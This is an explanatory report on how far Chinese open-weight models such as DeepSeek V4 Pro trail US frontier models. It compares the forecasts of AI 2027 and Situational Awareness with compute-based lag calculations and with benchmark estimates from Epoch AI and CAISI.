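# DeepSeek, Chinese Open-Weight Models and the Lag Assumed in AGI Scenarios

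## What the AGI scenarios assumed about China

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields. American companies lead the attempt to build it, with Chinese companies their closest rivals. Several Chinese companies, of which DeepSeek is the best known, have let anyone download their models. How far those models trail the American ones, and why, matters to forecasts of how AGI will arrive. A two-year lead would give a country time to stop and examine a dangerous system, but a two-month lead probably would not. Two widely read forecasts, *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025), put China behind and predicted that it would catch up largely by stealing.

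Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, or in hours of chip time. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date, and the lag is how long ago the US frontier reached the capability of today's best Chinese model.

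### Two forecasts and a company

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of the future that its writers intend as a prediction. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI*, a blog post from early 2025, distinguishes it from fiction by requiring that events obey probability and cause and effect, and that details fit both each other and the present state of the world. Much of a scenario's usefulness comes from its early chapters, which readers can check. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop Materials and Learnings* describes a workshop where participants wrote five-stage stories running from the present to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), then considered how much seeing the early stages come true would change their predicted dates for the last one. The weakness of the form is that a story has to follow one path, even where its writers think several are about equally likely.

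Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. The story begins in mid-2025 and later splits into two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". In the race ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and reaches superintelligence in December 2027. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The five considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later, and they have since revised their dates. They regard the chapters up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because those chapters mostly extend existing trends. Those chapters include the Chinese lag of mid-2026 but not the theft of early 2027.

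*Situational Awareness* is more an argument than a story. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, released it on June 4, 2024. Lawfare called it a "book-sized manuscript" and said it claims that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027 and that whichever of the US and China reaches superintelligence first will gain a decisive economic and military advantage. Aschenbrenner was also raising money for an investment fund based on this thesis.

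DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. It became famous for V3, a general language model released in December 2024, and R1, a model released in January 2025 that reasons at length in writing before it answers. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, cites public evidence that both competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training on roughly a tenth of the compute and budget. Aschenbrenner wrote his forecast before either model existed, and Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote theirs just after both were released.

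### Six months behind, then a theft

*AI 2027* gives the leading Chinese company an invented name, "DeepCent", and a footnote lists DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba among the real companies with strong AGI projects. In mid-2026 DeepCent is "about six months behind the best OpenBrain models", and China holds about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute. China gets this compute by smuggling banned chips, buying older ones, and making its own, which are about three years behind the best chips Taiwan makes for American firms. According to the footnotes, China's stock of AI compute doubles in a year, from the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip of 2024) to 3 million. Huawei's domestic chips supply a little over half of the increase, smuggling supplies 30%, and legal imports make up the rest.

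Kokotajlo and colleagues give two reasons for the lag: US export controls on chips, and a Chinese government that does not yet strongly support AI. They credit DeepCent with "very impressive work with limited compute" and say the chip shortage limits what its good researchers can achieve. They also put OpenBrain's American competitors three to nine months behind. DeepCent's six-month lag is in the middle of that range, so it does not by itself point to anything peculiar to China.

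The figure takes some account of R1. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, a competitive model, a month later in January 2025. According to the footnote, the true gap was wider because OpenAI presumably had a model as good as R1 internally a few months before it released o1.

In mid-2026 the General Secretary, who had preferred manufacturing to software, commits to AI and starts to nationalize the research. Companies begin by sharing ideas, and by the end of the year they share weights and divide tasks among their data centers. A collective led by DeepCent uses almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to a single secure site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

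Pooling does not close the gap, because OpenBrain's models are doing part of its research. With its model Agent-1, the company makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without it. A rival with weaker models gets less of this help, so it falls behind on methods however good its people are. This also makes weights worth stealing, since the thief gets research labor along with a product. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that Agent-1's weights would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%. Chinese intelligence has been collecting American methods, but it expects to get the weights perhaps only once, so it waits for a better model. In February 2027 it steals Agent-2, which can triple OpenBrain's pace of algorithmic progress.

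The theft helps China less than one might expect. In August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain but progressing at half its pace, mainly for lack of compute. China has 10% of the world's compute, while OpenBrain alone has 20% and all US companies together have 70%. Each month of lag also represents more algorithmic progress than before, because OpenBrain's AIs multiply its pace by 10 in June and by 25 in August. A two-month lag in August therefore equals at least 20 months of algorithmic work at the old human pace. The six-month lag of 2026, at a multiplier of 1.5, equals about nine. By the scenario's own numbers, China's lag gets shorter in calendar time, but its lag in algorithmic progress roughly doubles.

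*Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, spells out an assumption about Chinese research that the main text leaves vague. Dean expected Chinese companies to keep publishing openly through 2026, partly because they would be too far behind to discover anything that would help the Americans. This claim is stronger than "impressive work with limited compute" suggests, and anyone can check it against DeepSeek's papers.

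### A lead in methods, and how to lose it

Aschenbrenner thought less of Chinese labs than Kokotajlo and colleagues did, but more of Chinese industry. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he rated Chinese models as equal at best to those of second-tier US labs. Yi-Large seemed to be in GPT-4's class on a public leaderboard, but it came out more than a year later. Another Chinese model had taken its architecture almost unchanged from an open Meta model. He could not think of a key recent breakthrough that had come from China.

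He worried less about chips because he thought China's 7-nanometer manufacturing process, about two generations behind the best, was good enough for AI. Huawei's 910B chip gave perhaps two to three times less performance per dollar than an Nvidia equivalent, but a determined state could make up for that by spending more. He expected electrical power to be scarcer than chips for the largest data centers, and in ten years China had built about as much new generating capacity as the US has in total. He wrote that China's path to competing was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms".

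On this view, China lagged because it lacked know-how. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead by default, with secrets that gave them the same advantage as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He thought the next advances would matter most. Labs would run out of internet text for training bigger models, and they were trying to get past that limit with reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and data generated by models. Without those methods, China would be stuck. He predicted that, with the labs' security as it was, the key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months, between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

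A stolen training recipe is no use to a lab without the experience to apply it, but Aschenbrenner argued that Chinese labs had that experience. They had already shown that they could run large training jobs, which takes skill that nobody can steal quickly. The recipe itself, such as the architecture or the right balance of model size and data, could be shared in an hour's phone call. This is a good argument, but engineers skilled enough to use a stolen recipe at once may also be able to find some recipes themselves, and he gave that possibility little weight.

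Aschenbrenner saw the theft of weights as the later danger, and thought GPT-4's weights would not have helped China much. He worried most about the theft of an automated AI researcher just as AI began to speed up its own development, which is very nearly the plot of *AI 2027*. The two forecasts differ more over the cause of the lag. In *AI 2027*, China remains short of compute even after a successful theft. Aschenbrenner thought China could build compute, and that the American lead consisted mostly of secrets.

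Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a later pair of scenarios, *2028*, in May 2026. In the first, the US tightens its export controls and stops Chinese labs from training on American models' outputs, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the US does neither, and China is "only a few months behind". In both, the gap depends on compute. Chinese labs keep up by using smuggled chips, renting data centers abroad, and copying American models through their outputs; neither scenario involves stolen weights. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and wrote the paper to argue for these policies, so its figures are better read as what it thinks is at stake than as a neutral forecast.

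### Ways for a follower to catch up

"Theft" covers several different acts in these forecasts, and some ways to catch up involve no theft. These methods differ in what the follower gets and what it must still supply.

- Reading. Labs and universities publish papers, code and weights, and anyone may use them. Aschenbrenner noted that nearly everything was public until a couple of years before he wrote, and that the leading US labs had then stopped publishing their advances.
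- Hiring. Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that this happens frequently, between countries as well as companies. Toner heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Much of this movement is lawful.
- Distillation. A developer trains a weaker "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies do it routinely with their own models: Google makes its cheap Gemini Flash models this way. It becomes contentious when the teacher belongs to a competitor whose terms forbid it. The student's developer gets training data and can shorten or skip some stages of the work, but as Toner stressed, it cannot obtain a whole model like this.
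- Stealing methods. The loot may be a few sentences from an internal chat. Dean set the threshold for a serious leak at about one kilobyte of a month's most useful secrets, and reckoned that around 1,000 employees at a leading US company had broad access to them.
- Weight theft. The thief copies the finished file, several terabytes for a leading model, and can run it and modify it straight away.
- Independent invention. The follower works the method out for itself. It may get a hint from outside, because some ideas show in the product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of a concept that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer.

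Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish most clearly between stolen weights and stolen methods. Stolen weights provide a capability immediately, with no further research. A stolen method is useful only once someone trains a model with it, which takes chips, data and skilled engineers, but it then benefits every later generation of models. Weights are therefore relatively more useful to a country short of chips, and methods to a country short of ideas. In each forecast, theft makes up for the shortage that the forecast attributes to China, though in *AI 2027* China steals methods as well.

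Some of these routes leave much better evidence than others. Distillation through a company's paid service leaves account records, and moving a file of several terabytes may set off an alarm, as it does in *AI 2027*, but a sentence that somebody remembers leaves no evidence. When a Chinese model uses a method like an American one, the resemblance alone doesn't show whether its makers read about the method, hired someone who knew it, stole it or came up with it themselves. In April 2026, Toner judged that distillation gave Chinese developers at least some benefit but was unlikely to be the main reason they followed so closely, and that it would be a mistake to make policy as if Chinese advances rested solely on theft.

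### The claims to test

The claimed lag is about six months in mid-2026, which has some early support. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Andrew Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission in April 2026 that Chinese models "have tended to be about half a year behind". Lohn, who works at the same center as Toner, gave no method for the estimate.

*AI 2027* and Anthropic's paper, at least, attribute the lag to limited compute. If they are right, Chinese labs should do well for the chips they have, and the lag should change when their supply of chips changes. Lohn raised a complication that neither forecast allows for in the period before the Chinese state recognizes the importance of AGI. In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable system, whatever it takes, while China is racing for wide adoption with free models that are good enough for most uses. Part of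 the lag could then be a matter of choice.

Both scenarios assume that China would narrow the gap with American labs through theft. *AI 2027* expects it to steal model weights, while *Situational Awareness* expects it to steal methods first and weights later. Strong original work from Chinese labs would count against both, but more heavily against *Situational Awareness*, because Aschenbrenner expected those labs to be stuck without American secrets. Distillation doesn't fit either account well, since it isn't the theft of a model or quite the theft of a method.

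Measuring the size has a catch of its own. *AI 2027* compares the best models that exist. Dean stated that China stays about six months behind the *internal* US frontier until the theft, and the scenario's summary puts the public months behind what the companies have in house. Outsiders can test only what the companies release. The two lags are related in a simple way:

lag between existing models = lag between released models + time the US company held its model back − time the Chinese company held its own back

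DeepSeek released R1 about a month after OpenAI released o1. If OpenAI had a model as good as o1 three months before that release, and DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it was ready, the lag between existing models was four months. A benchmark of released models that puts Chinese models four months behind could therefore be consistent with the six months assumed in the scenario, while a measured lag of six months could mean that the scenario underestimated how far behind China was.

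## Why less computing power should mean a lag of months

*AI 2027* put China six months behind without showing how a chip shortage would produce a lag of that length. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, defended the assumption in *Why America Wins*, a follow-up post for readers who thought it had underrated China. The group expects China to trail by three to six months through 2028. It praises Chinese talent, infrastructure and companies, but writes that "in the end, it all comes down to compute".

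### A country's chips and a company's chips

By their estimate, the US had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15%, and other countries 10%. They expected the shares to stay about the same through 2027, even with continued smuggling and growing Chinese production. According to public reports, Chinese companies spent a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Sanctions also made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, according to the post.

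The American lead could be only six months despite five times the compute, because many companies share the American total. Google, which probably had the most chips, had about 15% of the world's compute, and OpenAI had 5–10%. DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and gathers 10% of the world's compute in one national project, while the leading American company has 15–20%, only 1.5 to 2 times as much as its Chinese rival.

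The AI Futures Project considers this generous to China, since tighter enforcement, slower Chinese pooling or a merger of American projects would each widen the gap. How much China pools matters most. If it doesn't pool at all, DeepSeek's 1% faces an American leader's 10–15%. Other Chinese developers are in a similar position: according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development.)

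The argument also has a time limit, because the post expects that China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the US also restricts manufacturing equipment. If AI doesn't start to improve itself rapidly until the 2030s, the group agrees that China will be in a strong position.

### Talent against chips

The post gives three reasons why China's research talent would not be enough to make up for its shortage of compute. A country with more good researchers might overcome such a shortage because better methods can substitute for chips. China has four times America's population and graduates twice as many PhDs in science and engineering, although the US also recruits from the rest of the world.

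The post argues that methods leak through products, papers and hiring, so neither the US nor China can easily keep a large lead in them. It also argues that the US is probably ahead in methods, since American models from the time of DeepSeek's R1 seemed to give more performance for their price.

The remaining reason is that research itself uses compute, because researchers have to train models to test their ideas. In the group's model, a research workforce 1,000 times larger, made up of AIs as productive as the best human researchers, made progress only 25 times as fast. On this scale, the post says, a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers". It adds that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labor.

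The 25-fold figure doesn't quite support that conclusion. If the speed of progress rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, that power is ln(25)/ln(1,000), or about 0.47, and quadrupling the researchers would make progress 1.9 times as fast. The true power is probably somewhat lower, because the hypothetical workforce is better as well as bigger. A Chinese project would also have less compute for experiments. If the powers for researchers and compute add up to 1, compute's power is about 0.53, and a project with twice its rival's researchers and half its compute would progress at about the same speed. With four times the researchers and half the compute, it would be about 1.3 times as fast.

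So talent could make a noticeable difference, and the post's argument that this wouldn't put China ahead depends on leaks. American labs would learn of Chinese discoveries and apply them with more chips. Large teams may also be hard to coordinate. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page summarizes a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argued that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers.

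### Turning a deficit into months

The post has no rule for converting a ratio of compute into a lag, but a simple one is easy to derive. Effective compute is the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given capability, it doubles effective compute. Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, that the follower always has 1/k as much, and that equal effective compute gives equal capability. The follower is then where the leader was when the leader had 1/k of its present effective compute. Going back L years divides the leader's effective compute by g^L, so g^L = k, and

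lag in years = ln(k) / ln(g)

Compute is commonly assumed to grow fourfold a year and methods to improve threefold, which makes g equal to 4 × 3 = 12. The compute figure now looks slightly low. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six.

The rate at which methods improve is much less certain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates six times a year. It combines 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and measures how capability rose with compute within families of Meta's Llama models, where each family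 was trained with a single recipe. It then attributes to better methods the part of the frontier's progress that extra compute can't explain. Depending on the family, the estimate ranged from one to 50 times a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guessed ten times a year, with an 80% interval from two to 50. His figure includes better training data and the later stages of training.

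The table applies the formula to the post's ratios, assuming that a deficit in chips means an equal deficit in effective compute. It illustrates the theory rather than estimating the actual lag.

| Comparison | Deficit (k) | Compute ×4, methods ×3 (g = 12) | Compute ×5, methods ×3 (g = 15) | Compute ×5, methods ×10 (g = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Chinese project and US leader | 1.5–2 | 2–3 months | 2–3 months | 1–2 months |
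| All of China and all of the US | 5 | 8 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| DeepSeek alone and US leader | 10–15 | 11–13 months | 10–12 months | 7–8 months |

Because the calculation uses logarithms, large changes in the inputs make fairly small changes in the lag. Tripling the compute deficit from fivefold to fifteenfold lengthens the lag by only about two-thirds. We can check the estimate against the results of Ho and colleagues without a separate figure for how fast methods improve. On their scale, a fivefold difference in compute corresponds to about 0.27 units of capability, and the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, so the lag is about six months.

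The formula can also be used to calculate the deficit from the lag. With g at 15, a lag of three to six months implies a deficit of about two to four, so the post's ratio of 1.5 to 2 accounts for only the low end of its own lag range. The rest of the lag must come from something else, such as incomplete pooling or the help OpenBrain gets from its own models.

All these figures measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present capability. The forward-looking lag, the time the follower will need to match the leader's present models, depends on the follower's own growth rate. The two lags are equal only if both sides grow equally fast. In August 2027 of the scenario, DeepCent is two months behind but progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, so it would need about four months to reach OpenBrain's August level.

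### Following costs less than leading

DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 sooner than the formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculatively guesses that OpenAI used 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. That tenfold difference should mean a lag of seven to ten months, but R1 came out about one month after the full release of o1. It came out only four months after the o1 preview, which first showed outsiders what a reasoning model could do.

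A follower can need less compute because it knows that its target can be reached, and often roughly how. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how fast this requirement falls. It fits a trend line to the models that reached a given capability with less training compute than any earlier model. By this estimate, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. If methods improve at that rate and compute grows fivefold a year, DeepSeek's 10- to 15-fold compute deficit gives a lag of about five to seven months, close to the half year that Lohn described to Congress.

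But this doesn't show how followers catch up. Epoch AI points out that the usual count of a model's training compute leaves out the compute that went into any larger model that generated its data. Distillation can therefore look like an improvement in methods in the figures.

Followers can do well with less computing power and few details of the leader's design. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of how DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins built a program that came fairly close to it. Epoch AI estimates that the team's program scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, using roughly half the training compute.

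*Keeping up with the GPTs* still doubts that imitation can make up for a tenfold deficit in compute. Leaders copy followers too, especially those who publish their models. A lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they still need to do the research themselves. Epoch AI thought distillation was more useful and guessed that it narrows the gap "several times". If distillation made a lab three times as efficient, a tenfold deficit would shrink to about 3.3-fold, and with g at 15 the lag would fall from ten months to five.

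The lag may also vary over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in the gap between open and closed models. A leading lab jumps ahead with a new kind of model, the others work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next jump. The measured lag will therefore be larger just after a jump than just before it, even if no lab's supply of chips has changed.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that smaller developers' progress could slow substantially if leading companies kept their innovations to themselves, but that they would still catch up in the long run as long as the field went on sharing some advances. A partial slowdown could matter over the few years that the scenarios cover. If the leader's methods tripled in efficiency each year while the follower's only doubled, a fivefold deficit would become 7.5-fold after a year, and the lag would grow from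 seven months to nine.

### Gains that need large-scale training

The table assumes that a new method multiplies everyone's compute by the same amount. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence against this. An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed recent improvements from a small model, singly and together, and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten in total, and other published innovations accounted for less than another factor of ten.

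Much of the missing progress seems to come from replacing an older architecture, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and underlies today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes. The Transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and amount of data, which also matters more at large scale, adds a factor of 3.7. Together the two changes account for 88% of the gains the team could explain, measured logarithmically.

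If they are right, a lab with fewer chips gets less out of the same published method, so its deficit in effective compute is larger than its deficit in chips. In the extreme case, all the measured progress in methods came from scaling up already known designs. Capability would then depend on compute alone, and g would fall to 5. A fivefold deficit would mean a lag of 12 months, and DeepSeek's deficit would mean 17 to 20 months. The pooled Chinese project would be three to five months behind, which happens to fit the range in *Why America Wins*.

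The extreme case is unlikely. Epoch AI notes that the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP and that the results depend on extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. In February 2026, Ho also observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was a more likely explanation than scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested this with public recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 1.9 times a year, through improvements available to anyone without a large cluster. With compute also growing fivefold a year, a fivefold deficit would mean a lag of about nine months.

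Scale may also affect who makes discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea with a large benefit at scale can look modest in a small experiment, so a lab without much compute may never recognize it. This supports the claim that talented researchers need chips. The American company Magic is a counterexample. It turned to efficiency because it lacked the chips of a large lab, and it reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. The comparison covers how well the models predict text, not what they can do after further training, but an efficiency gain of that size is still larger than any deficit in the table.

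### When models speed up research

The formula also assumes steady growth, but growth was not steady in 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before it is trained to reason or follow instructions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used figures that OpenAI published to calculate that its loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If effective compute is really growing that much faster, and OpenAI's rivals can use the same methods, any given deficit now corresponds to a much shorter lag. If they can't use them, the deficit itself is growing.

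A LessWrong user, gw (2026), offered a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then gained two years of ordinary research progress at once. If so, the long-run average is a better guide than the recent slope. When Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he also pointed out that loss is an incomplete measure of capability because it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

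When progress is faster, the same lag in months means a larger gap in capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models that don't reason. A six-month lag used to mean a gap of three points and now means one of seven, about the distance from o1 to GPT-5.

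That difference could widen if better models make better research assistants. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on the index has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising. If it reached 15%, progress would accelerate even without more chips or staff. If the 9% compounds, a lab seven points ahead of its rival is about 1.8 times as productive at research. The advantage is smaller if the rival can pay to use the leader's models, and larger if the leader keeps its best model to itself.

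Even a modest advantage can widen the lag. Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year for both the leader and its rival, and that the rival's methods improve threefold a year while the leader's improve 50% faster, as OpenBrain's do with Agent-1. Within a year, a twofold deficit in effective compute becomes 3.5-fold, and the lag grows from three months to about four and a half. But if AIs doing research need large experiments as much as human researchers do, Cunningham and colleagues expect the gains from better models to shrink unless the supply of chips grows as well.

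## Benchmark measurements of the lag up to DeepSeek V4

The compute formula gives a Chinese lag of anywhere from one month to well over a year, depending on its inputs, so it cannot replace testing the models. Test results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, also disagree. DeepSeek put the model three to six months behind the frontier, while a US government evaluator put it about eight months behind. Both compared it only with released models.

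### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. No single benchmark measures the lag well, because developers can train for it and the best models soon solve nearly all of it. Combining many benchmarks works better, but few models have taken the same ones. Evaluators get around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. In its simplest form, each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and

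probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its capability. Software finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. Two models can be placed on the same scale without sharing a test, as long as other models connect the tests they took. The odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. So if one model has twice another's odds on an easy task, it also has twice the odds on a hard one.

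The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar formula to scores on whole benchmarks and gives each benchmark a slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. An increase from 140 to 150 on the index would raise a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

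One way to convert a difference in capability into a lag is to find two of the leader's models that scored just below and just above the follower's, then compare release dates. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on April 20, 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 151.6. The US frontier stood at about 150 from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, until November 18, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore between five and eight months behind. This method assumes very little, but it can't be more precise than the spacing of the releases.

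The other method is to draw a trend line through the frontier models' scores and find when it passes the follower's score. A straight line from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro reaches 151.6 in late September 2025, which makes the lag about seven months. This method gives a single figure and depends less on the timing of any one release, but it treats the frontier as rising smoothly when it actually rises in jumps.

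Ho and colleagues, whose paper is the basis of the index, acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, although both methods assume it can. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The general ranking is still fairly robust. *Messier* (2026) fitted the one-parameter formula to a separate collection of benchmark results, and its ranking of 74 models correlated at 0.84 with Epoch AI's. But two rankings can agree closely and still imply different lags, because a lag depends on the distances between models as well as their order.

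### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models day by day from 2023 to December 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese model so far and measured the time since the best US model had last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4, and was never less than four months. Every model at the frontier throughout was American.

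Under this rule, the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model scored 145.3 in July 2025, and later releases from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek that year did no better. OpenAI's o3, released in April, had scored 146.8, so by mid-December the lag was about eight months.

That figure depends heavily on the definition of a tie. If Epoch AI had treated scores within two points as equal, the Chinese models would have matched o3. The lag would then have been only five months, since the next US model to beat them, Grok 4, came out in July. Epoch AI's interval for o3 ran from 144.5 to 148.8, so the data are consistent with either lag.

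Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose makers keep the weights private. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models lagged by three months on average (3.5 before rounding), with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months.

| Comparison | Period | Average lag | When the follower counts as level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months | Its score is within one point |
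| Open-weight and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months | The difference is not statistically significant |
| Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months | It scores higher in at least 5% of resampled datasets |
| Open-weight and closed models, stricter rule | January to May 2026 | 6 months | Its best estimate is higher |

The three-month and seven-month figures differ mainly because not all open-weight models are Chinese. Meta released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, and Epoch AI rated it on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. There was then no gap between open and closed models until OpenAI released o1-mini that September, but the gap between China and the US remained because Llama is American.

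The methods differed as well. The October comparison used a looser definition of a tie. It also averaged the lag over levels of capability instead of over days, which gives less weight to long waits between releases.

By 2026 the leading open-weight models on the index, such as Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1, were Chinese, so the last two rows of the table roughly measure the Chinese lag. The four-month figure looks too low. The open-weight models were eight points behind on average, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. The stricter rule's six months is closer to that. Epoch AI says its estimate might still understate the gap because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading closed labs don't always release their best models.

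### CAISI's tests of V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates AI models for the US government. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to test leading Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced results for three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best US model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The difference was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks.

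In December, CAISI reported on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out on November 6. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but CAISI called it only a modest improvement on V3.1. It solved 56% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 55% for V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, both solved 40%, while GPT-5 solved 74%.

Kimi K2 Thinking's lag varied by task. In software engineering and cybersecurity, it scored below Anthropic's Opus 4, which was then more than five months old. But on one mathematics contest it scored 93%, slightly above GPT-5, which was then three months old.

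### CAISI's test of V4 Pro

To evaluate V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) placed models on a single scale using the one-parameter formula, which it fitted to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It drew trend lines through the leading models of each country. CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and published the results on May 1, 2026.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
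|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% | no result |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
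| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% | 92% |
| Overall score | 1,260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

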